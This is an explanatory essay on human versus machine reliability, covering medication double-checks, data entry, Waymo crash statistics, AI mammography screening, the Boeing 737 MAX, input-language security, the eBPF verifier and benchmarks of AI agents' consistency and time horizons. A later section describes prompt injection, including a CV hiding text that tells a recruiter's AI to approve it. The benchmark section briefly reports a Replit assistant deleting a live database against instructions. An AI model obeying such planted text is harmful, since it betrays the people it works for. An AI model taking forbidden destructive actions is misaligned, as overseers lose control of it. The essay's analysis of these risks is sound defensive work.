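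One person's answer can depend on another's. Bob may see Alice's answer before he works out his own, or trust her because she is usually right. Both may also be less careful because they know the other is there. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital that required a second check for many drugs. In more than 90% of those checks, the second nurse already had information from the first that could influence the result. The study found no significant link between these required checks and fewer errors, but so few doses went unchecked that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

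Dependence also affects successive actions, since a crew that misreads an alarm may then choose the wrong procedure. The newer NRC work therefore includes a way to model this dependence.

### Data entry and dispensing

A simple program can be much better than a person at checking for errors. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering data from 30 paper sheets. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and compared the screen with the paper by eye. The third typed everything twice, and a computer flagged every difference between the two entries for them to resolve. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and it wasn't significantly better than not checking.

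The comparison is fair because everyone worked from the same kind of sheet. People did the reading and typing, and the computer did only the comparing. It was a general-purpose computer running a small fixed program, and it needed no training. It can't flag a mistake that the typist makes the same way both times.

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms Processing* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared typing with scanning on the same paper questionnaires from 200 patients. Typing the answers once produced 0.37 errors per 1,000 fields. Typing them twice and reading the tick boxes by scanner each produced 0.046, about an eighth as many. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few errors, but the scanner clearly matched double typing, the most careful manual method.

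Tick boxes are easy to scan because a program only has to measure how dark each box is. Handwriting is harder to read and usually needs a trained system. The questionnaires contained few handwritten numbers, and the study found no significant difference between the methods on those. A typist could easily act on a margin note such as "I ticked the wrong one", but a program that checks only the boxes would miss it.

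How hospital pharmacy staff use a program can matter as much as the program itself. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events before and after Implementing Bar Code Technology in the Pharmacy* (Poon et al., 2006) compared more than 100,000 doses dispensed before a hospital pharmacy introduced bar code scanning with about 250,000 dispensed afterwards. Where staff had to scan every dose, the errors that bar codes should prevent fell by 93% to 96%. Where they scanned only one dose from each batch, those errors fell by 60%, but the ones that could have harmed a patient became 2.4 times as common. The program matched bar codes equally well in both cases, but it couldn't check doses that nobody scanned.

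### Driving

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars count as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they need no human driver within set limits, such as particular areas and kinds of weather. Self-driving cars are trained, because no engineer could write a rule for everything a pedestrian might look like. But they are trained for one job, so they are far less general than a chatbot.

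According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

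These figures use methods from papers by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, relays the company's description of two newer peer-reviewed studies, one of which also accounts for time of day. Time of day matters because people crash two to six times as often as average between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do. Over 127 million miles, that study found 359 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. Just over half of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

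Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so an independent analysis is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contact, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

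In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would or might have reported. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, but that is based on only two crashes.

Whether a reasonable person would have reported a crash is subjective, but the result doesn't depend much on borderline cases. The researchers put 39 of the 64 crashes in the "maybe" category. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 others as too minor.

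The two analyses also closely agree on the percentage reduction in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, a reduction of 81%. Both rates are well under half of the corresponding rates on Waymo's website, which cover a longer period, count injuries more broadly, add an allowance for unreported human crashes and give more weight to the streets that Waymo uses most. These differences happen to raise both rates by about the same factor, so the percentage reduction hardly changes. Comparing Waymo's rate from one source with the human rate from the other would be misleading.

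Even so, neither comparison includes motorways, and the cars and the people drove in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for this. Waymo also decides where its cars operate and has remote staff who assist them, so people may have helped with some of the hard cases.

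The human average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider that average a fair benchmark for how people actually drive, but note that it doesn't measure how well a person could drive. Waymo could therefore beat the average without beating an alert, sober driver.

Crashes of driverless cars injure fewer people partly because many of the cars are empty. Almost half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies with comparable human crashes. About 28% of the driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty seats, rather than better driving, account for roughly 42% of the gap.

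Driverless cars and human drivers also have different types of crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions in Jang's data, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up smaller shares of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' descriptions into crash types, and it matched the official codes only 74% of the time. Correcting for the measured mistakes strengthens the finding about single-vehicle crashes, but the evidence on turning crashes is less certain.

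Unusual failures don't show up in these averages. In 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle knocked her into its path. A human driver would probably have guessed that she was underneath. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash.

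Waymo's good results do not extend to self-driving software in general. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system also meant to drive at Level 4. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills on their list and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They tested it in simulation and on a track, so the ratio may not hold in ordinary traffic, but the gap is very large. Deaths are still too rare for a direct comparison, even at Waymo's mileage.

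### Reading mammograms

Breast screening allows a cleaner design because researchers can randomly assign women to different methods. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the Swedish MASAI trial divided 105,934 women equally between two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a trained AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

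The trial therefore compares two radiologists with a team of radiologists and an AI that never made the final decision. In the AI group, two people still reviewed the cases that looked most dangerous. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of easy and hard cases, which no study of driving can guarantee.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results, which are 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They are a good measure of failure because they include cancers that everybody overlooked at the time, though others grew later.

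ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this difference as a 12% reduction. That is correct as arithmetic, but the rates correspond to 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial set out to show that the AI method was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and it succeeded. It didn't establish that the AI method prevents interval cancers.

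There is better evidence that the AI method finds more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. The summary by epocrates also gives the 73.8% and 98.5% figures.

But most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening (338 instead of 262), not from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, but others were presumably important to find early. The AI group later had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, which is encouraging, but these are again small numbers.

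Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer readings. A programme with too few radiologists could value that as much as the extra cancers found, and it would justify using AI even if screening with it were only as accurate as screening without it. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, so other programmes may get different results.

A different Swedish study comes closer to comparing machine with person. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system examine the mammograms of the same 55,581 women. The two radiologists' readings led to the detection of 250 cancers. The AI's flags alone would have led to about as many, 246, and those of one radiologist plus the AI to somewhat more, 261. Radiologists still handled the hard cases,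 because they discussed every flagged mammogram before deciding whether to call the woman back.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

People entered data, drove cars and read mammograms before machines took over those jobs. Automation can also add a job that nobody did before, so every failure at that job is a new one.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS to the flight-control computer. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

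On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

MCAS was a fixed program that ran on working hardware and met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Running it on three computers and taking a vote wouldn't have helped, because all three would have used the same false reading. A pilot can check a strange reading against the other sensor, the horizon and the altimeter, and would be very unlikely to push the nose down 20 times because of one instrument.

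Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews out of 100 reacted correctly within ten seconds. That 1% failure rate was optimistic, since Swain and Guttmann's handbook would have put it closer to 25% for skilled people diagnosing a changing situation under extreme stress. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, only one landed safely, on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash.

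Boeing corrected MCAS mainly by changing the software. The new version compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and never further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

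## Does generality cost reliability?

Boeing made MCAS safer partly by limiting what it could do. If restricting a machine usually makes it more reliable, a general-purpose machine may fail more often than a specialized one. An engineer argued roughly this in the comments on a post on the forum LessWrong.

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Liron (2023) predicted that AI would converge on "goal-complete" systems, which accept any goal as input and act effectively to achieve it. Liron compared this to the development of electronics. Early video games had their own logic circuits, whereas a microwave oven or an electric toothbrush today contains a general-purpose chip programmed for its job.

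### The engineer and the post's author

The engineer replied that general-purpose chips succeeded because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable. A microwave can use a chip that carries out many unnecessary operations, since hardly any of them go wrong. He thought the AI of the day was far too unreliable for the same reasoning to apply.

In his own work he chose a microcontroller, a very small computer on a single chip, over a $5 Linux computer wherever he could. The microcontroller was $3 cheaper, but he stressed that it was also simpler and more reliable. He expected engineers to treat AI similarly. Before letting a general AI steer a bus or approve expenses, they would train a smaller model to copy it on that one job, restrict the inputs and stop any further learning. He added that a system with spare computing power and a running memory of its own thoughts is very hard to debug,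 because nobody can reconstruct everything that was happening inside it when it failed.

Liron answered that a general chip and a specialised circuit are made of the same gates and get their reliability from them in the same way. Software can even improve reliability, because a program is often easier to get right than a complicated circuit and can monitor and correct itself. Liron saw "no reason to expect such an unreliable component in AGI", and expected a general AI to be at least as reliable as a narrow AI at the narrow AI's task.

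Liron seems to be right about hardware. A microcontroller is a general-purpose machine, since its owner can load a different program. By choosing it, the engineer avoided unnecessary software. Linux has millions of lines of code that a water heater doesn't need, and any of them could contain a fault. But the main point was about AI, and Liron offered no AI component comparable to a logic gate. A general AI built from a language model inherits the model's errors, however good the chip is.

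Another commenter raised the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no search method beats any other on average over all possible goals. For example, if a prize is in one of two boxes, looking in the left box first works in half of the possible cases, and so does looking in the right one first. The theorems hold for narrow and general systems alike, so they don't favour either. The commenter also wrote that people care about only a tiny share of all possible goals, and that progress in AI consists of making systems good at those.

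### Where the extra failures come from

Each added option multiplies the number of situations that may need testing. A program with 20 on-off settings has about a million combinations, which a computer running a million tests per second can try in about a second. With 40 settings, it would need 13 days, and with 60, more than 36,000 years.

Testers can skip most combinations if they know the settings don't affect one another. But the number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

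*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes a failure of this kind in web certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. The format let a certificate list several names. OpenSSL, a widely used piece of security software, read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the names of two banks further down the list, and Firefox accepted the certificate for any website. An attacker could put their own site's name first, pass OpenSSL's check and then pose as a bank. The attack worked without crashing any program, because the programs interpreted the same certificate differently.

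A wider range of inputs also makes test results less informative. A lift controller receives button presses and a few sensor readings, so its maker can test most of the situations it will face. A chatbot can receive any text. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters, and a billion tests would cover almost none of them, so the tester has to assume that the untested messages resemble the tested ones.

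Extra features also give attackers more to build with. According to Sassaman and colleagues, an attack on a program is itself a kind of program, which the attacker writes as input and which runs on the target's bugs and ordinary features.

### Input languages that are too powerful to check

One response is to give a machine no more power than its job needs. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) recommends that people who publish information on the World Wide Web use the least powerful computer language that is suitable. If a weather service publishes a plain table, anyone can write a program to search, average or plot the data. If it publishes a program that displays the weather, other people usually have to run the program to find out what it does. The paper adds that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure.

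"The Rule of Least Power" also mentions exceptions. Anyone can see what a one-line program that prints "2+2" will do, even in a powerful language, and clumsy workarounds for the limits of a weak language can add complexity. Mendelsohn later agreed, on a mailing list, that the rule is about making information on the web reusable and isn't a general law of design.

Sassaman and colleagues propose as a general principle that "computational power is privilege" and that designers should grant as little of it as possible. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats all the valid inputs to a program as a language, and the part of the program that accepts or rejects inputs as a machine for recognising that language. A very simple machine can recognise a date written as eight digits, because it has to track little more than its position in the date. Text with nested brackets requires additional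 memory, because the machine must remember which brackets are still open. If the input can be any program in a full programming language, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether its effects are safe.

Their example is SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Many websites insert a visitor's typed text into an SQL command. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types something that the database executes as part of the command. Developers often try to filter out dangerous text with simple patterns, but such patterns can't follow nested structures, so attackers find ways around them. Later versions of SQL can express any computation, which makes a perfect filter impossible. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small part of SQL that the website needs and rejecting everything else. A library catalogue, for instance, might accept only searches by title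 or author.

Taylor Hornby, writing on the field's mailing list, objected that an input with a simple form can still make a machine do complicated things. His example was a programming language with eight symbols that can express any computation, although a program needs little more than matching brackets to be valid. He added that checking an input perfectly doesn't fix a bug in the code that then processes it. He is right on both points, so designers have to restrict what an input can make the machine do as well as its form.

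A checker for such a language can be extremely useful if its only errors are rejecting safe inputs. A summary of the theory, hosted by Dartmouth College, therefore goes too far when it claims that no partial solution is likely to be good enough for separating safe inputs from unsafe ones. The warning is fair for filters that let some unsafe inputs through.

### A restriction that works

The eBPF verifier is a checker of this kind. It vets small programs that extend the Linux kernel, for example by filtering network traffic. A bad one could crash the computer or leak its secrets. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* lists some of the rules, including that a program must finish within a reasonable time and must not read memory that nothing has written to yet.

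The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and records the range of values that each register, a storage slot in the processor, could hold. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier examines one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier can skip a path if it has already approved the same point in the program under conditions that include the current ones.

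To limit its own work, the verifier stops after inspecting a million instructions and rejects the program. Every pass through a loop counts, so a loop that runs 20 instructions 100 times uses about 2,000 of the million. Before Linux 5.3, the verifier rejected all loops. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can reject any program that it can't check to the end.

But the verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. If the first takes 300 bytes, the second can take at most 500, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the start and the length of the second record separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions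 with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected safe programs. In 27 of these changes, the developers had to split a program into smaller ones.

*BeePL* (2025) notes that the verifier has also sometimes accepted unsafe programs. An extension to the verifier lets users submit a proof that a rejected program is safe, which the kernel then checks. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, and showed that an attacker could use forged proofs to get unsafe programs accepted. They wrote a replacement and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs. It rejected the forgeries and was 1.3 times as fast. A proof checker is small enough to verify this way, but nobody could do the same for every program that users might want to add to Linux.

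### From the average case to the worst case

A failure probability per demand is an average. If f(x) is 1 when the machine fails on input x and 0 when it succeeds, and P(x) is the chance that x arrives, the failure probability is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs. When an attacker chooses x, P(x) no longer matters, and the attacker can make the machine fail if f(x) is 1 for any input they can find and send.

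Adding a feature can lower a program's average failure rate but make its worst failure more harmful. Suppose a payroll program fails on 10 requests in 10,000, always harmlessly. Its owner adds a feature that answers employees' emails. Emails now make up half of all requests, and the program fails on 1 in 10,000 emails, so the overall failure rate drops to 5.5 in 10,000. But one of the new failures might let an attacker redirect an employee's wages, which was impossible before.

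The rarity of a fault offers little protection against someone who searches for it. An attacker who tries a million random inputs per second on his own copy of a program has a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion fault within 17 minutes. He can then use it against anyone who runs the same program. Developers can run the same search, which costs them least before they release the program.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), leading AI web agents completed over 99% of their tasks on ordinary pages, but every agent tested was highly susceptible to pages designed to manipulate visitors.

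### Hidden instructions and fraud

Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an AI system reads, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. Websites can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

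People don't separate information from instructions perfectly either, and fraudsters rely on this. A clerk may pay a false invoice after reading a convincing email that claims to be from the finance director. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and has to deal with some customers who lie. The employer can't expect the worker to detect every lie, but can use ordinary software to cap the refunds. OpenAI has written that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

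The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between scams and prompt injection misleading, because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents against scams with and without injected instructions, and found that the effect of adding the instructions varied sharply between models. This suggests that resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

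The comparison is still useful for deciding how much authority to give an agent, because a cap on refunds limits losses whether flattery or hidden text tricked the agent. It is less useful for estimating the total damage. A fraudster has to persuade each clerk separately, and a clerk may become suspicious and phone a colleague. An attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, and the attacker can practise in private. But a developer who finds a fix can update every copy at once.

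It is hard to tell whether people or AI agents are easier to fool. People reported about $16 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025, but their failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. *SusBench* (2025) directly compared people and agents on a milder form of manipulation, website designs that nudge visitors into choices they didn't intend. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of these designs, and the best of five agents avoided 68.3%.

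### Why general hardware can be the safer choice

Generality can also improve reliability, because a product with many uses has more people to find its faults. Suppose a chip has a design fault that shows up once in 10 billion hours of operation. A thousand specialised chips running for a year would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it. In the same time, a hundred million general-purpose chips would run into it about 88 times, so somebody might notice and report it.

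In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. A specialised chip with such a rare fault could have been used for years without anyone noticing. But wide use exposes faults only after a product has gone on sale, and more easily in the features that people use most.

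If a universal machine runs one fixed program, testers need to check only that program's behaviour. The chip in a lift could run a chess program, but testers need to check only how it controls the lift. This stops being true if an attacker can use a bug to run their own instructions, because they can then make the chip do anything it could be programmed to do. Sassaman and colleagues would like hardware that can restrict itself to the simple kind of machine a job requires, so that a successful attacker gains less.

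### Turning a general system into a narrow program

The engineer and Liron agree more than their exchange suggests. The engineer would reduce a general AI to a narrow one before giving it authority, and Liron expects a general AI to solve many problems by designing specialised hardware for them. Both approaches use a general system to produce a narrow one that people can test before relying on it.

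Multiplication shows why this helps. Suppose a language model that writes its answers directly gets 95% of six-digit multiplications right. At 1,000 requests a day, it gives about 50 wrong answers, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

Now the user asks the model, once, to write a multiplication program. The model may get this wrong too, for example by storing the result in a common 32-bit format that can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. The program would multiply three-digit numbers correctly but fail on every pair of six-digit numbers, because their smallest product is 10 billion. Testing only three-digit numbers would miss the fault, but one test with six-digit numbers exposes it, and the user can then ask for a corrected version.

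Random tests catch common faults but usually miss rare ones. A fault that affects 1% of pairs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. A fault that affects one pair in 10,000 has a 90% chance.

The user can test the program on every pair of six-digit numbers. There are 900,000 × 900,000 pairs, or 810 billion, so at 100 million pairs per second the test takes two and a quarter hours. The test needs only addition to work out the right answers. For each first number, it starts with the product for 100,000, which is the first number followed by five zeros, and adds the first number again each time the second number goes up by one. If the program's output depends only on the two numbers, a program that passes has no systematic fault on those inputs, not even a deliberately planted one. For ten-digit numbers, the same test would take more than 25,000 years, so the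 user would need a proof instead.

The user then freezes the program, so that any change requires a new test. The model's 5% error rate in multiplication no longer matters, because the program does the multiplying. But if the model still copies the numbers from each request into the program, it can copy them wrongly, just as Alice could still press the wrong keys on the calculator. A form that passes the numbers straight to the program prevents the model's copying errors.

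The engineer's other suggestion, a smaller trained model with restricted inputs, gives a weaker guarantee because nobody can test a model that reads number plates, for example, on every photograph it might receive. Freezing the model at least keeps today's test results valid as long as the photographs stay similar.

Some jobs, such as writing a fair obituary, can't be reduced in this way because nobody can write the test. Many others can be partly reduced. An agent that pays invoices might need a language model to read them, but a few lines of tested code can add up the amounts and refuse any payment above a limit.

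## How reliable are today's general-purpose AI systems?

A spending limit caps the damage if an agent misreads an invoice, but it doesn't make misreading less likely. The owner also needs to know how often the language model gets its part of the job right. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

### Testing the same agent five times

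The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA is a collection of questions that usually require searching the web, reading files or doing calculations. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a government website. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a booking. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

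Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when somebody rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones.
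- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it. They also gave the agents five reworded versions of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those a hurried user might type, and made tool calls fail at random. In another test, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

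They measured outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. The only other possible scores with five runs are 1, if they all end the same way, and 0.04, if they split three to two. One run that ends differently from the other four therefore lowers the score by nearly two thirds.

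Testing an inconsistent agent with five runs makes it look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because some sets of five runs will agree by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### Two years of small gains

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

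Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more. The formula may also be part of the reason, because it gives a perfect score for failing every time, so a small model that can't do the hard tasks will look very consistent on them.

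Rewording the request caused more trouble than technical faults did. Some models stayed about as accurate, but others became much less so, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different web search. Most agents seemed to handle failing tools easily, but the test may have been too gentle. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, but in their outline of the code, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of success. If it ran that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error the agent had to handle.

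Newer models were clearly better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, the agents were still badly overconfident. Only the newer Claude models improved there, and only modestly.

An owner can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check. An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Agents' ability to separate right from wrong answers improved somewhat on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and some of the most recent models got worse.

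The newest models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and most violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rare violations can still do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They acknowledge that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

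Under the formula, an agent that is right 80% of the time can have a true consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, depending on whether its failures fall on the same tasks every time. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible value is 0.96. Measuring consistency as well as accuracy therefore adds little information when accuracy is close to 100%, but it still adds some at 80%.

They add that researchers keep inventing harder tests, so models will stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future. This argument applies less to specific tasks such as reading invoices, which don't get harder as models improve. A better reason to keep measuring is that 99% accuracy on the original wording of a request is little evidence of how accurate a model will be on other wordings, or of how much damage the remaining 1% does.

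The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each set with only one version of the surrounding software. A language model judged the safety violations and could have misjudged some. The choice and weighting of the measures are partly subjective. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study included only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models on τ-bench may be due to chance.

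### How people do on the same tests

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) report in *GAIA* that people answered 92% of the benchmark's questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plug-in tools got 15%. In October 2025, the best agent listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) got 64.8% on the same 165 GAIA questions that Rabanser and colleagues used. That result is a year old and the agent's model dates from May 2025, so the gap with people has probably narrowed since.

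Rabanser and colleagues tested no people and give no human figure for τ-bench, so their study can't show whether people are more consistent than agents or cope better with rewording. Repeated attempts are hard to arrange with people, because someone who has found the number of acne patients will remember it. But airline staff could handle the 26 customer requests under the same rules, and different people could get different wordings. Without such results, "low consistency" means low compared with a perfect score, which people wouldn't get either.

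### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes people an hour in five minutes.

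METR also calculates a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50% and about 3 hours at 80%. It gave only a lower bound for the 50% horizon because its current tasks can't reliably measure longer ones. Users who will accept no more than one failure in five therefore have to limit jobs to about three hours' work, instead of the two days' work they could hand over if they accepted one failure in two.

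Even an 80% success rate is far below what most unsupervised jobs require. Estimating the horizon at 99% requires an assumption about how the risk of failure builds up during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, makes the simplest assumption, that the failure rate is constant for each minute the task would take a person, so an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life.

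Under the model, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt), so the 80% horizon, −ln(0.8)/λ, should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, −ln(0.5)/λ. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. For Mythos Preview, the prediction is more than 5 hours, but the measured horizon is 3. The predictions for other recent models are also too high. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted METR's kind of curve to METR's published results. In the newer of two data releases, the slopes for nine of the ten strongest models imply an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. In the older release, the ratios for two strong models, o3 and GPT-5, are 0.27 and 0.29, which are closer to the predicted 0.32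 but still below it.

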